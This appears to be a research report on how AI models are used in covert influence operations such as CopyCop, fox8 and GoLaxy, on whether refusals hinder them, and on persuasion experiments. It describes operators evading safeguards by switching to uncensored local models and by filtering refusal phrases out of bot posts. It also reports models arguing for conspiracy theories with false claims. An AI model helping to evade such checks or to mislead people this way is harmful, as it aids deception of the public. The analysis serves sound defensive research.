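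Bans are more effective when companies share information. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed "No Bell", an operation, probably Russian, that published articles in African news outlets under the name of a nonexistent scholar, Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account and Meta removed the Facebook pages. The operator would have had to replace both, along with any following the pages had gained. But the operator had also used Google's Gemini, so OpenAI's ban removed only one source of text and images.

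How quickly providers act also matters. Anthropic says it disrupted a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network could build a real audience. By then, the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The first article by one of Iran's invented journalists appeared in July 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced its ban on the operators. It isn't clear when they started to use ChatGPT, but their articles had plenty of time to reach readers.

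### How a closed model exposes its users

Operators who use a closed model give its provider evidence about themselves. The user who asked for help against Takaichi revealed staff numbers, tactics and targets that outsiders would otherwise have struggled to discover. Some of these claims matched public evidence. For example, the user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and the American broadcaster Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such obituaries were spreading.

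In "Trolling Stone", a campaign to defend an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan pasted in instructions for running the operation, including a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their connections, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. A few of the Cambodian scammers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

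A small amount of AI use can expose a much larger operation. OpenAI began investigating the International Burke Institute, the sham research body, by looking at promotional posts that ChatGPT had written. The posts led investigators to the institute's website, where 34 of the 36 articles they checked had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. ChatGPT had written none of the site's articles. Linvill made a similar point about Dark Clark, whose operators were caught partly because they wanted an easier way to write reports.

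A refusal stops the provider from learning more about an operation only if it drives the user away. If ChatGPT's refusal in mid-October had driven the Takaichi user away for good, OpenAI would not have received the later status report. But the provider can learn about propaganda without the model helping to produce it, because the incriminating information is in the request. It is therefore sensible for the model to refuse to help attack a named person while the provider continues to monitor the account.

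### What providers cannot count

Case studies can't show how many people gave up after a refusal. If ChatGPT refuses to write fifty fake comments, the user may abandon the idea or switch to an uncensored model, and either way an investigator has nothing to write about. OpenAI learned what happened after the Takaichi refusal only because the user came back. The published cases therefore leave out the people who gave up after a refusal and many of those who didn't, so they can't be used to tell which group is larger.

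Provider reports also overrepresent careless operators. Operators who write incriminating reports in ChatGPT are easier to catch than those who ask for one ordinary paragraph at a time, and those who use only local models appear only if someone else exposes them. OpenAI saw only the work that the Dark Clark operators did on ChatGPT, and they may have written other material with other models, so the case does not show that Russian operations generally use AI for paperwork.

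The companies choose what to publish, and Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel rather than typical. Neither company gives the figures needed to judge refusals, such as how many requests from these accounts the model refused. Both also benefit from appearing vigilant. OpenAI had a further interest in the two Chinese campaigns, because one attacked the data centres its business depends on, and accounts linked to the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. This interest may help explain why OpenAI gave two campaigns with almost no audience their own report, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

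Much of the detail in providers' reports comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate. Employees write status reports to impress their superiors, and Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI and Anthropic check such claims against public posts where they can, but Anthropic acknowledges that it can't follow an operation once the content goes live. In its account of an operation for officials of the United Arab Emirates, for example, the overview refers to ghost-written testimony delivered at the UN Human Rights Council, but the case study says Anthropic can't confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

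Claims about effects need even more caution. OpenAI said in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that its services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations it had found. But OpenAI cannot know what audiences those operations would have had without them.

Providers could publish more useful evidence than they do now. For every account that their investigators later tied to an operation, they could find the first request the model refused and report how many users then stopped, reworded the request or moved on to another task. Unlike a handful of selected cases, these figures would show how often a refusal changes what an operator does next, though not who had switched to another company's model.

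## What outside investigators have found in live operations

Journalists, academics and security companies can study an operation whichever model it uses, while model providers can report only on their own customers. But these outside investigators see only what the operation publishes and what its operators accidentally expose. Their best-documented case is CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, a Russian network of fake news sites. It used an OpenAI model in 2023 and was very likely running uncensored models on its own servers by 2025.

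### DCWeekly, the forerunner

The network grew out of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. Its reported owner was John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy who fled the United States for Russia in 2016. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts.

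The rest of the site was filler that made it look like a real newspaper. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, changing little except the name of the source. On 20 September, the wording became original, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One article from that day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it, and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

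*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) uses this sudden switch to compare a real operation before and after it adopted AI, which researchers can rarely do. It draws on 22,889 articles that DCWeekly published between April and November 2023.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the site's busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Topic diversity (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
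| Average score for mentioning guns (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Average score for US domestic news (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Average score for international news (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of staff.

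The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is weaker. Wack and colleagues calculated a diversity score for each article and averaged the scores, so the result measures how many topics a typical article mixes rather than how many the whole site covers. The evidence that the sources changed is more convincing. Before the switch, the operators depended on a few partisan sites that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could take a neutral report from a mainstream outlet, or a Russian one that needed translating, and have the model add the slant. They also had the model score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which to use.

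Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, and asked how much they agreed with the main argument. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the AI-written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods; the ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

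AI helped the operators produce more articles without an obvious loss of quality, but did not make the articles more persuasive. The survey participants had agreed to read the articles, so the survey can't show how many people would have come across the site on their own.

### What the operators asked for

In March 2024, the security company Recorded Future identified a dozen linked websites, including DCWeekly, that posed as local news outlets in the United States, Britain and France. Some of them shared security certificates with DCWeekly, and all sent their traffic data to the same analytics server. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) reports more than 19,000 articles on the sites other than DCWeekly. Each site appeared to publish automatically every hour.

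The operators often published the model's notes along with its articles. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site included the instruction for the model to take a "conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Other notes described an article as cynical about NATO and favourable to Donald Trump and Russia, as the user had requested. Recorded Future concluded from this text that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

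Refusals did little to stop the network, probably because most of its requests, like those for the bus comments, looked like ordinary writing work. The model also often explained what it had done, which caused the operators more trouble than its refusals did because it gave investigators evidence.

The CopyCop network was soon active again after it was exposed. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) describes 120 new websites, nearly all registered within three days of the first report. The sites had 1,041 invented journalists with AI-written biographies. In response to the report, the operators also moved most of the sites from Russian to American servers, stopped using the analytics server that had linked the old ones, and left fewer traces of AI in the text.

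Hardly anyone on social media shared the AI-written articles on the new sites. The stories that spread were apparently made by hand, often with a faked video. The bulk articles served as camouflage for those stories. Operators typically let a site fill up with rewritten news until they needed it to launch a fabricated story.

### The move to uncensored models

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the operators were very likely using uncensored models on their own servers instead of a commercial service. Several pieces of evidence point that way:

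- **Dougan's own words:** At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and described asking the Russian state news agency TASS for articles with which to fine-tune models.
- **A script on television:** In June 2025, Dougan told French journalists that the network ran its own models. The footage showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running models locally.
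- **An exposed login page:** In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with such models.
- **Leftover text:** An article from February 2025 included a model's statement that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- **Funding:** The US Treasury found that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had paid for an AI server. According to ScienceBlog, the GRU also paid for the network of websites and for the apartment that housed the server.

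Together, these are strong evidence that the network ran its own models, and fairly strong evidence that it used Llama. The evidence for any particular version is much weaker. Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose knowledge ended at about the right time, and picked the two most popular uncensored versions, dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b and Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored. It calls both "likely" in the report's summary, but in the detailed discussion it says only that one of them is potentially in use.

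A model's popularity is weak evidence that the network uses it, because people have published thousands of uncensored models. A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also often wrong, as Recorded Future acknowledges. Dougan wanted to fine-tune a model on Russian news, and if that happened, the network may be using a private version.

### Why the network moved

Dougan publicly cited bias, complaining at the round table that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and calling for training models "from the Russian perspective". A model that never refuses may still describe the war in Ukraine much as Western newspapers do, so removing refusals would only partly solve that problem, which would explain the request to TASS.

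The *Washington Post* reported another reason in October 2024. According to documents it had obtained, some of the GRU's payments came after Dougan's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems that spring. If so, restrictions on access contributed to the move. Neither account gives refusals as the main cause, and the network had already published thousands of slanted articles, which suggests that refusals were not much of an obstacle.

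The move may have lowered the quality of the operators' output. Recorded Future found signs that they struggled to get the models to answer in JSON, a format that lets software put an article's headline and body in the right places, and suggests that removing the safeguards may have made the models worse at following instructions. The models' small size is at least as likely an explanation. Both candidate models have only 8 billion parameters, and in the experiments on removing safeguards, careful methods barely reduced a model's abilities. Besides, the network had also published stray notes when it used OpenAI's models.

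The network kept growing despite all of this. Recorded Future counted at least 200 new websites in 2025, on top of 94 it had already found targeting Germany's election. At least 141 of the new sites posed as French media. The network also published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili for the first time. These totals overstate its active size, because only 6 of the 35 new American-themed sites had carried one of the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. Recorded Future says the network's stories routinely reach Category Three or Four on the Breakout Scale and have reached Category Five.

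### The network in 2026

CopyCop remained active in 2026. A March update by the research group Gnida Project (*Disinformation update*) named Hungary as a new target, and DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes attempts to make the Baltic countries look unable to defend themselves. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that NewsGuard counted 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, with 274 million views, or about 8 million per claim. The view count includes posts by influencers, and the figures don't show how many of the claims involved a language model.

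In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* that the data confirms funding from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. The data also includes messages from Yuri Khoroshevsky, reportedly a GRU officer, who regularly sent proof of payments for the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Dougan has consistently denied working for the Russian government, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025).

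The payments Hock describes predate the apparent move to local models, so they support the account of who paid for the network but not the claim that it used Llama. The messages also show that Dougan gained little from the network's success. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he was by then short of money and complaining to friends in Moscow about Russian internet censorship.

### A botnet that posted its refusals

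Investigators found another network, fox8, because some of its accounts had posted a language model's refusals by mistake. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used to begin a refusal. Many of the results came from people sharing their conversations with the chatbot, but others came from automated accounts, which led them to the network of 1,140 accounts. The accounts used stolen photographs, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious websites, many connected with cryptocurrency.

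Software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably tell these accounts from human ones. Without the refusals, investigators would have had to identify the accounts by how they worked together.

Alignment therefore helped to expose fox8 but didn't prevent it. Refusals only expose accounts this way if the model refuses fairly often and nobody checks the posts. Suppose a model refuses one request in 100, and each account automatically posts 200 answers. About 87% of the accounts will post at least one refusal, compared with about 2% if the model refuses one request in 10,000.

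An uncensored model could reduce refusals that much, but so could a simple filter that discards drafts containing phrases such as "as an AI language model" or "I can't help with that", if it caught 99% of refusals. An operator can write such a filter in a few minutes and keep using the aligned model. Searching for refusals is therefore likely to find careless operators and beginners, and fewer of them as filtering becomes well known.

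Uncensored models can still leave text other than refusals in published articles. After CopyCop switched to one, its articles from 2025 still included remarks about rewriting the source and keeping its main details. The model produced these remarks while complying with requests, so removing refusals did not remove them. Using a second model to check each article before publication probably would remove them.

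### GoLaxy and a failed Russian project

Investigators can learn far more about an operation from leaked documents than from its posts. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects data from social media, builds psychological profiles and writes messages for fake personas, with the help of DeepSeek's models. GoLaxy had also assembled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans.

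The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy was building and whom it was studying, but weaker evidence of what the system could do, because companies exaggerate when describing their products to customers. The documents also refer to work in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they do not show that the company ran a campaign against Americans or changed anyone's mind. GoLaxy told the *New York Times* that it had not built a bot network or done any work related to elections.

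GoLaxy's use of DeepSeek does not by itself show that the company ran a model on its own computers, since DeepSeek also sells access to its models online. The company also may not have needed an uncensored version, because a model trained to avoid criticising the Chinese government may readily write in its favour.

Meduza's *The Russian 'counterterrorism' unit behind Alexei Navalny's poisoning* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Russian outlet iStories, reports that a branch of Russia's FSB security service commissioned an AI system from Mikord, a company in Kazan, in spring 2024. The system was based on Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, and the project collapsed after a year and a half.

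The FSB wanted the system to search news outlets and social media for signs of dissent. This is surveillance rather than an influence operation, and it is not evidence that the FSB also used Llama, an American open-weight model, to write propaganda. The case shows that a Russian security agency was willing to build on an American model, and that free access to a model does not guarantee a working system.

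### How investigators identify a model

Outside investigators rarely have direct evidence of which model wrote a post. They usually infer it from mistakes, leaks or the operators' own statements.

| Operation | Model identified | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | A notice left in an article | Models can misstate what they are |
| CopyCop, 2024 | OpenAI models | Instructions and notes left in articles | Other models can write similar notes |
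| CopyCop, 2025 | Uncensored Llama 3 | Dougan's statements, a script, a login page and reports of funding | The exact version is a guess |
| fox8, 2023 | ChatGPT | Refusals posted by accident | Most posts contain no such clue |
| GoLaxy, 2025 | DeepSeek | Leaked company documents | They don't show how the system was used |

Leftover text is the weakest kind of evidence on its own. Developers often train open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT, and such a model may claim that OpenAI made it. OpenAI could check its records to confirm that a customer generated a particular article, but nobody outside the operation can do that for a model on a private server. Investigators therefore need several independent clues, as Recorded Future had in 2025.

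This difference distorts any count of which models operators use. Suppose 50 operations use closed models and 50 use open-weight ones. Providers catch 40% of those on closed models, while outsiders identify the model in 4% of the others. The public would know of 20 operations on closed models and 2 on open-weight ones, and might conclude that about 9% used open-weight models when the true share was 50%. These detection rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so nobody can tell from the number of published cases what share of operations have moved to open-weight models.

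Investigators also examine some operations more closely than others. CopyCop attracted years of attention from several organisations, and its suspected operator gave interviews. Investigators might never find a quieter network that rewrote news with a local model and checked the results, or they might find it without discovering that it used AI.

### What the cases show about displacement

CopyCop is the clearest public example of an influence operation that moved from a closed model to an open-weight one. It kept publishing, added languages and created hundreds of websites. The Chinese status reports that OpenAI obtained also mention local models, but OpenAI could not confirm their use.

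The case fits Musser's prediction that operators will leave a closed model once it becomes inconvenient and a usable open one is available. To make the move, somebody had to pay for a server and a place to keep it, and get the software to work.

Other Russian operators have stayed with closed models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that those who promoted the International Burke Institute were still using ChatGPT almost two years after newspapers had described Dougan's server.

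It is unclear how much CopyCop lost by giving up OpenAI's models, because no one has compared its articles from before and after the move to Llama, as Wack and colleagues did for the first switch. Such a study could show whether the weaker model reduced the network's output or made its articles less credible. Even if quality fell sharply, the network might not have lost much of its audience, since people, rather than language models, made most of the stories that spread in 2024.

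## How far AI-written operations reach and persuade people

Alignment restricts only what a model produces, so it helps most against operators who struggle to produce enough text. CopyCop published thousands of articles that hardly anyone shared, which suggests that some operations have trouble reaching readers. But in experiments, many people who read a model's arguments or talk with it change their minds.

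### Seven tweets from one prompt

Operation Fish Food is OpenAI's name for a group of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that one user had generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. One tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

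OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is a reasonable reading of a very small sample, but follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. OpenAI also didn't compare these tweets with human-written ones from the same accounts, so we can't tell from this case whether AI-written tweets do better or worse.

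A refusal would have cost this operation a few minutes of typing, and the large account would have kept its followers.

The Chinese operators who attacked Sanae Takaichi posted a lot but reached few readers. By their own count, only 0.3% of one unit's 50,000 posts got more than 300 shares or comments, and some of those shares and comments may have come from the operators' own accounts. If the rate stayed the same, another 50,000 posts would produce at most 150 more with that much engagement.

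Text is also a small part of a serious campaign's cost. The main Fish Food user asked ChatGPT to edit or translate plans for interference in Africa that involved local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At the prices in the worked example of Musser's cost model, 100,000 usable posts would cost about $12,000, or 2% of that budget. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that anyone had carried out the plans.

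### Ratings across published cases

None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI exposed, all in May 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The table shows OpenAI's ratings for some later cases.

| Operation | Rating | Evidence of its audience |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | 1 | Little or no engagement on X |
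| Bogus Bylines, comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| Vague Focus | Low 2 | One account with 17,000 followers, probably taken over from someone else |
| International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| Stop News, in 2024 | 3 | Real organisations that acted as "information partners" |
| Fish Food | High 3 | Large accounts on X and Telegram |
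| Trolling Stone | Low 4 | Articles on regional news sites in Argentina |
| No Bell | Low 4 | Articles on African news sites |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | 4 | Articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Dark Clark | 5 | Press reports and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament |

Every operation rated 4 or 5 got its material into real news outlets or prompted them to report on it. The same operations did badly on social media. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, and No Bell's most popular Facebook page had about 3,000 followers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 operations and sees that those that place content in real outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

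The scale's definition partly explains the pattern, because an operation reaches Category Four by breaking out into mainstream media. An article that 200 people read on a regional news site can therefore score higher (4) than a tweet with 150,000 views (3). Bogus Bylines offers a somewhat better comparison, since the same Iranian operators planted articles and posted comments. The comments attracted little attention, while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. But an outlet's follower count doesn't measure how many people read a particular article, and nobody has published readership figures for these articles.

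View counts can also overstate an operation's impact. Stop News, a network of sham news sites, had a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader whose 50 videos averaged 5,100 views. OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. OpenAI (2024) had given the network a rating of 3, mainly because of its partners.

The highest published rating rose from 2 to 5 in less than two and a half years, but this doesn't show that better models made operations more effective. Dark Clark was rated 5 because of a fake official email to schools in Peru, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

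### Whether text is the bottleneck

Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, has argued that distribution is the main obstacle for influence operations. Michigan Public (2024) quoted him as saying that operators will struggle without "the distribution systems to land it in front of people" in a credible way. AI gives them more text and better translations, but it does not give them an audience. The figures above mostly support him, and Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that distribution probably costs more than content.

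The argument is weaker when an operation wins its audience through good writing, as Darren Linvill suggested was the case with Bogus Bylines. The operators could lose access to an outlet and its readers if a model refused to polish a long article, but they would lose very little if it refused to write short comments under a news story.

Operators may also be building assets for later use. The International Burke Institute's posts got few views, but OpenAI considered its infrastructure more significant than its audience because the operators could expand that infrastructure over time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* credits ChatGPT with helping to build the institute, including its papers and its index of national sovereignty. But OpenAI says that neither the articles nor the country reports came from its models. The case therefore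 suggests that operators can build an impressive front from stolen articles and may not need a language model to do it.

Other defences also partly explain the low reach. Platforms delete many posts before investigators can count them, and providers ban some operators before they have built a following. An operation that reached millions of people without being caught would not be in the table. The published cases show that producing text cheaply is rarely enough to attract an audience, but they do not show how often AI-assisted operations succeed.

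### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models told to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues.

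The average condition raised agreement by 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The table shows how much each change added to a model's persuasiveness.

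| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | 3.5 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Persuasion training for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Persuasion training for closed models | 0.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

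Post-training therefore affected persuasiveness more than model size did. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in their post-training, so a developer can make a model much more persuasive without making it larger.

Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots more persuasive by training a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a participant's opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. Fine-tuning models on the most successful conversations did not significantly change how persuasive they were.

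Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and bypass the safeguards of closed models. But their own small system depended on a closed model, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator would have to get a similar fine-tuning job past the provider's checks or train an open-weight model as the reward model. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion would be another obstacle, though not for a well-funded government.

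Even without the reward model, the small Llama had about 70% of the older GPT-4o's effect. This suggests that an operator who switched from GPT-4o to a weak open-weight model after a refusal would lose roughly 30% of the effect.

### Arguing for false claims

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and much of the extra information was wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims didn't explain the persuasion, though, since telling a large Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate but no more persuasive.

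Those experiments covered ordinary political issues, on which a model can find true arguments for either side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name one they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

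The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed by fine-tuning. The model raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference was not statistically significant, so having the truth on its side gave the model no clear advantage on average. But large changes of mind were more common when it argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

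The other experiments used GPT-4o with its safeguards, then GPT-4o with an instruction to argue truthfully, then four newer models with their normal safeguards. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | +13.6 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 23% |
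| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

The top two rows compare the same model with and without its safeguards, which the experiments on social networks did not do. The safeguards made almost no difference, because GPT-4o hardly ever refused to promote a conspiracy theory even with them. The two groups took part in separate experiments, but this probably matters little because the model behaved so similarly in both.

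Training can make a large difference. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in the theory fell. An operator would choose one of the other three models, but the result matters for the public because a company that builds a chatbot on GPT-5.2 would find it harder to make the chatbot mislead sincere users. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly in this test, although Claude models complied least often in InfoOps Bench, so a low compliance rate for writing propaganda posts evidently doesn't carry over to conversation.

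Telling GPT-4o to be truthful removed about two-thirds of its effect. In some conversations it began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o, because it selected true facts and left out their context. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this tactic from operators who never ask a model to lie. Operators write the instructions and would leave out the one to be truthful, so the approach works against misuse only if developers train the model to be truthful.

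Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked with a model that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to below its original level. A real influence operation would not send a correction right afterwards.

In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also had participants write a social media post about their theory and rate how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If so, the people an operation persuades will not necessarily spread its message, though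 the posts in this experiment were never published.

### From a survey to a feed

Taking part in these experiments differs from scrolling through posts. The researchers paid participants, and nobody else was there to disagree with the model. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the model addressed a theory the participant had chosen and was unsure about, so it could respond to that person's doubts. Someone scrolling past a tweet may not finish reading it, may distrust the account, and can read the angry replies underneath.

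Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants in full after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so payment doesn't fully explain why people kept talking. These participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, though, and the researchers doubt that many people would start or sustain such a conversation outside a survey.

A rough calculation shows how much a post's effect depends on its reach. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that reading GPT-4o's 200-word message raised agreement by about 7 points. If 1% of the people who see a post read it as attentively as the survey participants did and are equally persuaded, the Fish Food tweet with 150,000 views would raise agreement among 1,500 people by about 7 points. The one with 57 views would probably persuade nobody, and the difference comes entirely from reach. The 1% is invented, and the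 true effect is likely smaller because a tweet is much shorter than 200 words.

The same caution applies to the survey in which Wack and colleagues tested DCWeekly's articles.

### When refusals could matter more

At present, models that refuse to write short posts for influence operations probably prevent little harm, because most such posts reach few people and operators can easily get the text elsewhere. The persuasion experiments are consistent with this, since they show how a model could persuade people who pay attention to it, and fake accounts rarely get that attention.

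Refusals could matter more if operations shift from posts to conversations. An operator can copy one good draft of a post many times, but a conversation needs a new reply at every turn, so a model that refuses one request in ten would often interrupt it. The model also receives more evidence of the deception as the conversation continues, especially if the operator has instructed it to pose as a particular person. Some operators already use models for conversation, such as the Iranian opposition group whose Claude-based agent impersonated an activist in live chats.

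Conversation also takes more labour. Ten thousand nine-minute conversations would take one person 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. A small operator could not manage that without a model. A team of 300 operators, as one Chinese province reportedly has, could do it in five hours each if they all wrote the language well. Refusals would therefore hinder small groups more than governments, as they do with ordinary posts, but either could switch to an open-weight model.

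Anyone running such an operation still has to find people who will talk. The Zurich researchers avoided this problem by choosing a forum where users ask strangers to argue with them. Most operators would have to approach people who have not invited a conversation. A fraud network can buy attention through advertising. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key source of engagement for the fake dating agency in Cambodia, which then moved its targets into private chats.

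### Harm without a large audience

Some operations can succeed by persuading a single person. In an operation that OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", users probably based in China had ChatGPT write emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The emails resembled attempts by a foreign intelligence service to recruit them, and one reply from the right official might have been enough. OpenAI could not tell whether the users had sent the emails or whether anyone had answered.

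Harassment works in a similar way, because its main audience is the victim. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described more than 100 tactics for pressuring dissidents and critics. The operators claimed to have targeted one pro-Taiwan account on X by posting hostile comments from over 50 fake accounts, sending the owner terrorist images in private messages and filing false complaints. They also claimed to have posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.

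Public evidence partly supports the operators' claims about their campaign against Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. They said they had provoked him into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. In November 2025, OpenAI found that X had restricted his real account and that a search for his name brought up several impostors. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction.

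According to the user's reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI could not verify most of these claims, and three of the targeted accounts, including Hui Bo's, were still active at the end of November. But a campaign could silence the one person it targeted and still rate a 1 on the Breakout Scale, so the low ratings in the table don't measure this kind of harm.

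Refusals are more clearly useful against harassment than against comments about electricity prices. The purpose of a request for fifty insults aimed at a named person is obvious, although ChatGPT has not refused such requests consistently. A refusal can also spare a victim some of the abuse even if the operators write the rest by hand, whereas preventing one post in a campaign that nobody reads makes no difference. But the operators could do much of what they described without a language model, including filing false complaints, copying a profile picture and sending violent images.

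## How well safeguards outside the model work

An operator can switch models in minutes, but still has to register accounts, log in, post and find readers, often on the same few platforms. These steps leave evidence that doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. Platforms vary widely in how well they act on this evidence. In a test in late 2025, the share of fake accounts removed within five weeks ranged from 4% on one platform to 96% on another.

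### How platforms detect coordination

Genuine users usually show "some level of uniqueness" in what they do online, according to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), so a group of accounts that lacks it is worth investigating. Two strangers may share the same link, but they are unlikely to share the same twelve links within minutes of each other. Detection software compares accounts in pairs, counts how often they post the same text or links or act at the same time, and connects the pairs that match unusually often. Platforms can also check whether accounts share a device, phone number or internet address, using data that outsiders can't see.

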